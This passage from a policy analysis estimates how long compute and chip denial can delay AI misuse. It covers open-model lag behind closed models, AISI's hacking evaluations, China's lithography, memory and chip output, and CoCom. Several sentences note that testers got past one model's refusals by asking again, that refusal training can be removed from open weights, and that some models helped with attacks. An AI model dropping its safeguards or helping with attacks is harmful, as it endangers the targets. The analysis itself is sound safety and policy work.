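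Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about 6-fold. The authors, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single measure of capability for 179 models. Then they looked at families of models that share a training recipe and differ in size, to learn how much extra compute alone raises the measure. They attributed the rest of the improvement to better methods. If compute raises capability by *k* for each unit of its natural logarithm, and better methods raise it by *Δb* a year, then

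*a* = exp(*Δb* / *k*) = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

The weak point is *k*, which could be estimated only from twelve of Meta's Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a rate of 4, and the Llama 3.1 family alone gives 20. The full range runs from 1, which means no progress, to 50. Including only the models with the best methods of their time raises the central estimate to 9.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. For each of a dozen levels on an index of model capability, the author found the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line through them. The compute needed to reach a given level fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 60-fold. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba are consistent with these high rates. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B,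 released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute, a rate of 40-fold a year.

These rates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI counts everything that lets a later developer catch up, including post-training (the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one) and distillation (copying from stronger models). Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, because they wanted to measure how much the methods themselves had improved.

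The rest of the difference comes from weak data. MIRI's method selects the model trained with the least compute at each level, so one mistaken compute estimate can distort a whole trend line, and the rates for single levels range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* added that developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. Recent models also reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

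It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. That could slow the spread a little, because a researcher can remember an algorithm but has to copy a dataset.

For nonproliferation, MIRI asks the right question, because a criminal can misuse a cheap model whether or not it got its abilities by imitation. But its 60-fold figure is probably too high. The author's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold, and the sceptical reader's was about 13-fold. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the index, has since changed it, so the forecasts are hard to check. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the strongest closed model scored 60 on the new version in June 2026. A weaker model had scored 65.9 on the old version nine months earlier.

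If the compute needed for a given capability falls 13-fold to 20-fold a year, a hundredfold compute shortage lasts between one and a half and two years. If developers stopped others from copying their models, the rate might be closer to 6-fold and the shortage might last two and a half years. At 16-fold, the hundredfold margin in MIRI's draft treaty would last 1.7 years instead of 4.2, though the treaty's ban on research and the lack of newer models to copy should slow the rate.

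### Downloading a model instead of training one

Few criminals will train a large model, because they can download one. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable chips can then run the models in private. Criminals therefore only have to wait until some company publishes a good enough model, a wait of months in 2026.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to have the higher estimated score. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests that their developers can't prepare for, and the leading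 companies don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, some of which would challenge a specialist with ten years' experience. The models also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It matched American models from February 2026 on the short tasks and got as far as an American model from November 2025 on the network.

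| Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | Best available each day | 4 months on average |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated attack on a company network (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Combined cyber benchmarks, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

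The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed by its tests. The longer lag Epoch AI found in October doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because the two organisations use different tests.

All these figures measure how long ago closed models were as good as open ones are now. Open models could take longer to match today's closed ones. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and it declined to predict whether open models would repeat them. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American test, but it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at turning software flaws into working attacks (The Decoder,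 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

By late October, however, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, whose developers publish the code of their security fixes before users receive the update. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

Safeguards do little once a model's weights are public. The developer can no longer monitor use, ban users or withdraw the model, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with attacks.

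Chip tracking doesn't help much at this stage either. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. Governments can hope to track chips in large data centres, but they can hardly track every gaming computer.

Denying chips to China can still lengthen the delay indirectly. Chinese companies made all the open-weight models in the table, so their distance from the American frontier largely determines the lag. By the earlier formula for leads, doubling the American advantage in compute would add about three months to the American lead. American companies, including OpenAI and Google, also publish weights, and their models would determine the lag if the Chinese ones fell far enough behind.

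A less demanding way to lengthen the delay would be to persuade developers in China and the United States not to publish models with certain dangerous abilities. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risks but reportedly leaves out open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Criminals threaten both countries, so the two governments have some common interest. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, American and Chinese members of a long-running unofficial dialogue discuss whether they could cooperate on this. If every developer held back, a criminal group would have to steal a model or train its own, and the delay could grow from months to the years shown in the first table.

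### Using the delay

A few months is far too short for a strategy that has to hold forever, but it may be enough to prepare for some attacks. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that controlling who has a capability becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. They recommended also reducing the harm that a capability does once it has spread. Toner calls the period between a capability appearing at the frontier and becoming generally available an adaptation buffer, during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

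Her examples for cybersecurity include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the newest models into widely used defensive software, and planning for recovery after a large attack. For biology she lists screening of synthetic DNA orders, broad vaccines and antiviral drugs, stocks of protective equipment, and better outbreak monitoring. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field.

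Under an adaptation strategy, denial has to last only until defences are ready, so *N* in the earlier formula becomes the time defenders need. They can also start before *A*, when the dangerous capability arrives, if someone forecasts it. A forecast made a year ahead and a six-month lag before the capability spreads would give them a year and a half. Toner therefore wants better forecasting as well as limited delays in release. She suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation want something similar, such as holding back new capabilities for a year or two, but argue in public for permanent control.

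The buffer for biological weapons may be the furthest along. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and Toner concluded that this buffer had already begun. If models that run on consumer hardware trailed the frontier by a year in biology, as they do in general, the buffer would have ended in 2026. But the one-year lag is for overall capability, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform experts with doctorates at solving problems in laboratory work.

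How long defenders need depends on the defence. A browser maker probably needs only months to shorten the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it. Replacing old equipment in hospitals and power stations probably takes longer than any lag measured in 2026. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes this to mean that the agencies no longer expect to keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users.

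Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 against the OpenAI agents that attacked it in July 2026, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted by The Next Web replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short, especially if AI advances quickly, several threats arrive together, or someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

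### What a shortage of chips still limits

A group that obtains a dangerous model still needs compute to run it, which is the best reason to deny chips to weak actors even after a capability has spread. A minor state with a few hundred chips might learn to attack one foreign network but would struggle to run enough copies of a model to attack thousands at once. Defenders with far more compute could use stronger models to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers exploit them.

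The limit does little to constrain ordinary crime, because single attacks are cheap. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A gang with $100,000 could make a hundred Firefox attacks at $1,000 each. It could also rent the chips, and the American rule on rented compute described earlier targets firms headquartered in China. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues that running costs are small beside the budgets of many bad actors, so what matters is whether a model can do the task at all. The sceptical reader answered that today's models are still far from catastrophic, and that cost does matter for the hardest tasks they can manage.

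The limit on scale lasts longer than the limit on access. The post cites an estimate that better methods make models about three times cheaper to run each year, excluding cheaper hardware. At that rate, a group with no new chips and a hundredth of the compute it needs for a large campaign would wait 4.2 years. That is at least twice as long as it would wait to train the model if training efficiency improved 13-fold to 20-fold a year. The extra years are useful against a minor state planning mass cyberattacks.

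Compute chokepoints do little to stop a group that wants to make one pathogen, because it has to succeed only once and needs few copies of a model to help it. But the group also needs biological materials, and better algorithms don't reduce the amount. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders however cheap AI becomes, so their screening is more like controlling uranium than limiting chips.

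## How long China needs to replace what it is denied

The strategies described so far need denial to last from a few months to several decades. How long it can last depends partly on how quickly China makes its own versions of the machines, memory and chips it cannot buy. For EUV lithography, the hardest of these to make, published forecasts range from 2027 to about 2041. Much of that disagreement arises because some forecasters are dating a first working chip and others are dating factories full of Chinese machines.

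### From a prototype to a substitute

A new production technology goes through four stages. The first is a laboratory prototype, which shows that the principle works, even if slowly or unreliably. The second is a working chip, which shows that engineers can combine the new machine with all the other steps of chipmaking. The third is volume production, in which many machines run around the clock and their owners can get spare parts. The fourth is competitive cost and yield (the share of chips that work), at which customers would choose the product even if they could buy the foreign one.

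For most strategies, denial ends when China reaches volume production, since a prototype adds no compute and a first chip adds almost none. Reaching a competitive cost matters less, because a government that considers AI vital can pay for expensive chips.

ASML is the only company that has taken EUV lithography through all four stages. It built a working prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips followed in 2019, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Much of the delay came from the light source. Each wafer needs a certain dose of light, so a weak source makes the machine too slow to be useful. The power figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV* and The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling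 behind China's EUV claims*. The delivery figures are ASML's, as reported by the Chinese technology site 快科技 in *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026).

| Year | ASML's progress with EUV | Power of the light source |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | First working prototype | |
| 2007 | Demonstration machines | About 10 watts |
| 2012 | Early machines expose wafers | Up to 11 watts |
| 2013 | ASML's supplier Cymer runs a stronger source for long periods | About 40 watts |
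| 2018 | Volume production | 250 watts |
| 2019 | First commercial chips | |
| 2025 | 44 machines delivered | |
| 2026 | About 65 machines expected | More than 600 watts |

Power hardly rose between 2007 and 2012, then grew more than twentyfold over the next six years. A straight-line forecast from the early years would have put success decades too late, and a forecast in 2001, based on that year's prototype, that chips would follow within five years would have been more than a decade too early.

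People who say that China is 15 years behind usually mean that China now has what ASML had 15 years ago. China will take 15 years to reach ASML's present position only if it moves at the speed ASML did. If China is *L* years behind and moves *s* times as fast as ASML did, it will take *L*/*s* years. With a lag of 15 years in 2026, China would reach ASML's 2026 position in 2041 if *s* is 1, in 2036 if *s* is 1.5, in 2034 if *s* is 2, and in 2031 if *s* is 3.

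China could move faster than ASML did because it knows that the technology works and roughly how. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters that "they aren't starting from zero". But ASML could buy the best parts in the world, including German mirrors and lasers, while China has to make many of them or obtain them secretly. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers and that each EUV machine has more than 100,000 components.

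### EUV lithography

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. The team includes former ASML engineers, some working under false names, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but it had not yet made a working chip. In October 2026 The Tribune still said it had not made one.

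The builders salvaged parts from old ASML machines and bought others through intermediaries. This is sensible for one machine but would be a poor way to build fifty, because the supply of second-hand parts is small. The main weakness is the mirrors, which Carl Zeiss of Germany makes for ASML. Each one takes months to make, and Chinese institutes haven't matched them.

China might need less time if it had a complete ASML machine to copy, though its engineers would still have to make every part. In June 2026, American officials suspected that a key ASML machine had reached China, which ASML denied, according to *La guerre des semi-conducteurs passe par ASML* (2026), from the French news site 24matins. ASML has also told Reuters that it never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

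A second effort became public in autumn 2026, when the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair. The company claims an output of more than 15 watts, 100 hours of continuous operation and 90 percent Chinese components. Nobody outside the company has confirmed these figures, and the company did not switch the source on at the fair. The Russian article *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) reports that staff at the fair expected to need three to five years to reach series production. It also lists an investment arm of SMIC among the company's backers.

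ASML's history allows a rough check. Its sources went from 11 to 250 watts between 2012 and 2018, a growth of about 1.7-fold a year. A commercial machine needs roughly 500 watts, or 33 times Langdao's claim. At ASML's pace that takes

ln(33) / ln(1.7) ≈ 6.6 years,

which means about 2033. Langdao also seems to measure its light where it is produced, while ASML measures it after mirrors have collected it. If only a third of Langdao's light survived collection, the date would move to about 2035. The comparison is crude, as Tom's Hardware warns, because companies measured under different conditions. Still, the company's own estimate requires its power to double or triple every year, and the source is only one part of the machine.

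The table below lists estimates for the whole machine. The last three were given as lags and are converted to years by assuming that China moves at ASML's speed.

| Who | What they expect | Year | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei, in unconfirmed reports | Volume production | 2027 | An internal goal |
| Chinese government | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 | A target to drive the engineers |
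| People close to the Shenzhen project | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 | Anonymous, and involved |
| Low, Turner and Dean | Machines at commercial scale | Late 2030s | Based mainly on one company's history |
| Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive | China is 10–15 years behind | 2036–2041 | ASML sells in China and opposes tighter rules |
| A senior manager at Zeiss | China is about 15 years behind | 2041 | Zeiss supplies ASML |
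| UBS, a Swiss bank | China is where ASML was in 2004 | 2041 | Based on published patents |

The 2030 date and the late 2030s estimate are compatible because the people in Shenzhen mean a first working chip and Low and colleagues mean commercial production. If a first chip appears in 2030, going from there to volume production in 2037 would still be faster than ASML managed.

China's targets have so far slipped. CSIS relayed reports that Huawei aimed to make 5-nanometre chips with EUV by 2026 and in volume by 2027, but by October 2026 there was no sign of either. Sceptics have also been wrong. SMIC made 7-nanometre chips without EUV in 2022, which few experts had expected. In April 2025 Fouquet said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV, but the prototype was already producing light.

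Fouquet gave the same range of 10 to 15 years in December 2024 (TrendForce, *U.S. EUV Export Ban Causes China's Chip-Making to Lag*, 2024) and again in November 2026. If he means how far China lags, then China advanced as fast as the leaders over those two years, but if he means the time China still needs, it got no closer. He also has a commercial reason to describe a wide gap, because it reassures shareholders and suggests that no further restrictions are needed. Zeiss, whose estimate Rahmoune reports in *Machine EUV : la Chine aurait encore 15 ans de retard* (2026), has nearly the same interests.

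UBS doubts that China will have a workable alternative to ASML's best machines within ten years, according to the Singapore newspaper 联合早报's *瑞银：中国未来十年料难赶上ASML顶尖光刻技术*. It based this conclusion on patents, especially those for light sources and lasers. Patents are public and the Shenzhen project is secret, so UBS may be looking at the less advanced part of the effort. CSIS expects that the United States might not learn of a major Chinese advance until one or two years after it happens.

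Chinese announcements probably err in the other direction, by overstating progress. Ahn Jin-ho, a lithography specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China publicises prototypes partly to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). Another Korean professor points out that state-funded projects have to show results to get more money. These motives don't prove any particular claim false, but working chips made with the prototype would be much better evidence of progress than another component shown at a trade fair.

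The evidence favours forecasts of no useful Chinese EUV production for at least five years. To have it by 2031, China would have to do in five years what took ASML fifteen, without ASML's suppliers. The case that production will start only in the 2040s is weaker, since it requires China to learn nothing from ASML.

### Older lithography machines and their servicing

What China's chipmakers can make in the meantime depends on ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reports that Chinese firms began producing their own immersion machine in July 2026, moving from prototypes towards limited commercial use. A three-year-old company in Shanghai leads production after absorbing teams from several start-ups.

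UBS expects China to be able to mass-produce such machines in two to five years, between 2028 and 2031. Low and colleagues use the mid-2030s as their starting point and think any date in the 2020s needs strong justification. Ahn says China claimed to have an older type of deep ultraviolet machine a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of it being used in mass production.

How long replacement takes depends largely on how fast output grows. Chinese plans amount to five machines a year, against ASML's 130 (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). At five a year, domestic makers would need 18 years to build as many machines as Chinese firms imported in 2024, roughly 90. If output doubled every year from 2026, it would reach 80 machines in 2030, which fits the UBS range. If it grew by half each year, it would reach that level in 2033. Output of a simple product with a ready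 market can double every year, but these makers would be scaling up a machine that customers have hardly tested.

More than 300 ASML systems run in China, according to IO+, and China is preparing to maintain them without ASML's help. Reuters describes a team of about 100 recent graduates who take apart and rebuild components of EUV and deep ultraviolet machines. They earn bonuses when a part works again. Auction sites in China were still selling older ASML equipment in October 2025.

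No forecaster has published a date by which Chinese engineers could maintain ASML's machines alone. A country that can build immersion machines can probably service similar ones, so the mid-2030s is a reasonable outer limit. China could become independent sooner for simple parts and later for lenses and lasers. The task is easier because ASML sells China only machines on a platform from 2015, which the company has since improved through eight generations. A well-maintained 2015 machine can still make the chips that Huawei uses today.

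China is replacing other equipment faster. Soha reports that Bernstein Research expects Chinese suppliers to have 28 percent of China's market for wafer-making equipment in 2026 and 52 percent by 2028. Neither figure is a good measure of progress in lithography, where the same firms remain weakest, and a fab with mostly Chinese machines still stops if the ASML machines it relies on break down.

### High-bandwidth memory

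Memory now limits Huawei's output. Most of the memory in Huawei's AI chips in 2025 was bought or smuggled from abroad, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading maker of this kind of memory, has faced somewhat weaker restrictions than SMIC, but it can't buy EUV machines or some other tools that make production efficient.

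The hard part is stacking a dozen or so thin memory chips, because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer succeeds 98 percent of the time, 78 percent of 12-layer stacks work (0.98¹²). At 95 percent per layer, only 54 percent do. A company can therefore show a good sample long before it can sell stacks in volume.

By Epoch AI's estimates, Chinese memory alone would support only about a quarter of Huawei's 2026 output. Since the stockpile of foreign memory is running out, Chinese memory makers would have to quadruple their output just to sustain Huawei's 2026 level. That would take until 2028 if their output doubles every year, or until about 2030 if it grows by 50% a year. The 2028 date agrees with Epoch AI's expectation that the weakness of Huawei's processors, not memory, will be the main limit from about then.

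These dates are for replacing the foreign memory that Huawei used in 2026. By then, SK Hynix and Samsung will sell faster generations, which CXMT would need longer to match. Memory makers already have enough lithography machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on new machines would start to slow them around 2029.

### Yield and density

Yield depends strongly on the size of the chip. In the simplest model, defects fall on a wafer at random, and the share of working chips is

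yield = e^(−*D* × *A*),

where *D* is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre and *A* the area of the chip. Suppose a process has 0.25 defects per square centimetre. A phone processor of one square centimetre works 78 percent of the time, while an AI processor of six square centimetres works only 22 percent of the time.

This is why phone chips are weak evidence about AI chips. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million Kirin phone processors since 2023, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin*. Those shipments show that SMIC can run its process in volume, but not what share of large AI processors are usable. AEI's figure that as few as a fifth of SMIC's 5-nanometre chips are usable is consistent with the example, though makers can also sell partly defective processors by switching off the bad areas.

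About 90 six-square-centimetre processors fit on a wafer, so at a 22 percent yield a fab gets about 20 usable ones. At that yield, Huawei would need about 80,000 wafers to meet its 2026 target of 1.6 million processor dies. AEI thinks the machines bought in 2024 could process several million wafers, so lithography is probably not what limits Huawei's output in 2026. Halving the defects would more than double the number of usable AI processors without any new machines.

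Density is harder to improve, because fabs without EUV already rely on repeated exposures. Huawei is trying to increase it by stacking circuits on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding and first used in the Kirin 9050. Huawei claims 53.5 percent more transistors in the same area for its 2027 phone chip than for the previous generation. By 2031 it wants a density that competes with a 1.4-nanometre process, according to *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* on the Vietnamese site Kiến Thức.

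Stacking shortens the paths that data travels and makes a better chip. But a fab still has to print each layer, so stacking doesn't produce more transistors from the same wafer area. Huawei could meet its 2031 target and still be far behind in output, which matters because China is short of total compute.

### Total output of AI chips

Even the number of chips Huawei makes is disputed. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Congress in 2025 that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, but Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that it delivered 300,000 in the first half of 2025 alone. Those deliveries may include chips Huawei didn't make, because it obtained more than 2 million processors from TSMC through a shell company until 2024. Lutnick also had a reason to present the export controls as effective.

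Huawei has the opposite incentive. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in autumn 2026 that the company estimates its Ascend chips outsell Nvidia's in China, but he gave no figures. Báo Hà Tĩnh puts Huawei at 572,000 chips, or 28 percent of the Chinese market, in the first half of 2026, and Nvidia at 678,000, or 34 percent. Huawei could have passed Nvidia since then. Either way, market share is a poor measure of compute. Xu concedes that each Ascend chip is weaker than Nvidia's and that Huawei can't meet demand in China.

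*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei moved the training version of its Ascend 960 forward by three quarters, to early 2027, and named a chip for 2029. The roadmap does not commit Huawei to a production volume, and Huawei admitted at the same event that supply was short.

Growth rates are more useful for estimating how long China needs. Huawei's deliveries rose 1.9-fold from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Nvidia's total output in 2026 is 25 times Huawei's. The next table uses that gap to show when Huawei would reach Nvidia's 2026 output, and when it would catch up if Nvidia's output doubled every year.

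| Huawei's yearly growth in compute output | Reaches Nvidia's 2026 output | Catches up with a Nvidia that doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2034 | Never |
| 1.9-fold | 2031 | Never |
| 3-fold | 2029 | 2034 |

The 1.9-fold rate doesn't account for improvements in chips, so Huawei's compute could grow faster. But the rate comes from a period when Huawei could still draw on stocks of foreign memory and TSMC processors. At that rate, Huawei would make about 3 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly the compute of the 3 million H200 chips in the Council on Foreign Relations' example. This agrees with the Council's estimate that China could not make that much before 2028 or 2029.

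According to the Russian site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the Institute for Progress expects China's total compute to rise from 4.6 million H100-equivalents to 8.8 million in 2027, about 65 percent of it on American-designed chips, including smuggled and rented ones. That is 1.9-fold growth, while the world's stock has been growing 3.3-fold a year. Goldman Sachs expects China to meet 66 percent of its own need for advanced chips by 2035, according to a headline beside 聯合早報's *瑞銀：中國光刻機落後ASML近15年*, which would leave China importing or going without roughly a third of what it needs.

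A strategy that needs China to stay behind therefore has no fixed deadline as long as Western output keeps growing, but one that needs China to stay below the 2026 level has until about 2031.

### More chips and cheaper power

Some analysts think China doesn't need to match the best chips, because it can link many weaker ones. Huawei has installed more than 1,000 of its Atlas 900 systems, each of which joins hundreds of chips into one machine. Matching the peak speed of a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B300s would take about 675,000 Ascend 950s, or 45 percent of Huawei's 2026 output if it made only that model. That output would be enough for two such clusters at most.

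CSIS similarly expects China to match American clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 chips, and possibly a million, but thinks a mix of chip sources will not be enough once a single model needs several million.

Cheap electricity does little to lower the cost of AI computing. In March 2025, the Colossus supercomputer held $7 billion of hardware and drew about 300 megawatts. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $180 million a year, against $1.75 billion a year for the hardware spread over four years. Free power would therefore cut the combined cost by about a tenth. Plentiful power does let China run inefficient chips in large numbers without waiting for new power stations, but this helps only if China has enough chips, and in 2026 it does not.

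China might also try a different route to advanced chips. CSIS describes Chinese research on making EUV light with electron beams and on processors made from materials other than silicon. It notes that IBM and Bell Labs once bet on X-ray lithography because conventional methods seemed to be near their limits. X-ray machines never replaced those methods. An alternative route could succeed unexpectedly, but it would have to pass through the same four stages and would start further back.

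### Whether controls speed up substitution

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the American bill on lithography machines would speed up China's development of competing technology, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that keeping a technology gap while still selling to China is better than cutting it off. ASML earned 33 percent of its revenue in China in 2025 and expects about 20 percent in 2026. Dassen has said that a ban on servicing would cost the company 14 to 15 percent of revenue. Nvidia also gains when governments believe China will soon replace foreign chips anyway.

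The argument is plausible even though it comes from an interested party, because a Chinese chipmaker that can buy from ASML has little reason to test an unproven domestic machine. A ban gives the domestic toolmaker customers, and serving them gives it the experience it needs to improve.

China's ambition to make its own chips came before the restrictions, but its lithography effort looks like a response to them. China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014. Its drive to recruit foreign-trained engineers and the six-year programme that produced the EUV prototype both date from 2019, a year after the United States began pressing the Dutch government to block EUV sales. In 2019 the United States also barred American companies from supplying Huawei without a licence.

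China can put more effort into replacing what it is denied and still make fewer chips than it would have without controls. People close to the Shenzhen project told Reuters that the restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production. AI Frontiers argues that SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips if it had received the EUV machine due in 2019 and more after it. If so, the controls improved China's ability to build lithography machines but reduced its ability to make chips. A safety strategy that has to work before the mid-2030s depends on how many chips China can make.

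Researchers could separate the effect of the controls from China's older drive for self-sufficiency, because the Dutch government restricted EUV machines in 2019 and the full range of advanced immersion machines only in 2024. If the controls cause the acceleration, Chinese patents, hiring and sales for each type of machine should jump after that type was restricted, without a similar jump for comparable machines that stayed on sale. UBS's patent data might allow such a test. Falling sales in China by foreign suppliers of unrestricted equipment would point to the older drive, though Chinese buyers may also switch early because they expect another ban.

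How much controls speed up Chinese substitution matters most for new controls. If the American bill passed in 2027, memory makers could keep installing stockpiled machines until about 2029. On UBS's latest date, Chinese machines would replace the banned ones in 2031, so a sales ban would cause at most two years of shortage. On the date given by Low and colleagues, the shortage would last about six years. If the ban also brought Chinese machines forward by a year, the shortage would be half as long in the UBS case and a sixth shorter in the other. Ending maintenance would take effect sooner, within 12 to 18 months, before any Chinese substitute is likely.

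### Catch-up years for each bottleneck

The years below refer to the milestone in the left-hand column. In most rows that milestone is volume production, and it is never full equality with the West. Where no forecaster has given a date, the last column explains the assumption behind the year.

| Bottleneck and milestone | Low | Central | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV: first working chip | 2028 | 2030 | 2034 | State target and project insiders in Reuters; the high year repeats the four-year slip from Huawei's 2026 goal |
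| EUV: machines in volume production | 2034 | 2038 | 2041 | Low: UBS's lag in 联合早报, covered at twice ASML's speed; central: Low and colleagues; high: the same lag at ASML's speed |
| Immersion machines in volume production | 2028 | 2032 | 2035 | Low: UBS in 联合早报; high: Low and colleagues; central: between the two |
| Servicing of ASML's immersion machines without ASML | 2027 | 2030 | 2035 | No published forecast; follows from the dates for whole machines |
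| High-bandwidth memory: replacing the foreign stacks used in 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | Epoch AI's output figures, if Chinese output grows 4-fold, 2-fold or 1.5-fold a year |
| Yield and density of large processors close to Western chips of 2026 | 2031 | 2038 | 2041 | Low: Huawei's density target in Kiến Thức; the others assume that good yields at this density need EUV |
| Total output: Huawei makes as much compute a year as Nvidia in 2026 | 2029 | 2031 | 2034 | Epoch AI's output figures; central growth rate from deliveries in Báo Hà Tĩnh |

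## How long past supplier coalitions and arms agreements lasted

China may need until the 2030s to make substitutes for the hardest items in the chip supply chain, but denial lasts that long only if suppliers keep refusing to sell. Past agreements among governments to withhold technology or limit weapons, and among companies to withhold goods from customers, give a rough idea of how long chip suppliers might keep cooperating.

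Each of these arrangements has a formal life, from founding to dissolution, and an effective life, during which its members do what they agreed to do. The two can differ by decades, and only the effective life adds to the years available to a safety strategy.

### CoCom

The closest precedent is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which the United States and its allies withheld militarily useful goods from communist countries. Its members agreed on a framework in November 1949, and it operated from January 1950 until they dissolved it in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. CoCom had 15 members by 1953 but was not based on a treaty. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, the governments probably had only a gentlemen's agreement to follow unanimous decisions,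 and CoCom had no means of enforcing them.

CoCom kept its lists secret, so two academics estimated their length from national lists and interviews:

| Date | Items under embargo |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
| September 1969 | 156 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

The number of items is a crude measure, since one item might be a minor chemical and another might cover all advanced computers. Still, the broad Korean War embargo lost 40 percent of its items within three years, while a list about half as long lasted for decades.

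Exceptions also weakened the shorter list. A member could ask the others to approve a single sale of an embargoed item, and the value of approved sales rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, roughly a tenfold increase after inflation. The United States wanted the strictest embargo but made about half of the requests, probably because its companies led the world in computers. Still, exceptions probably helped CoCom survive, because a government with a large order at stake could ask for permission instead of leaving.

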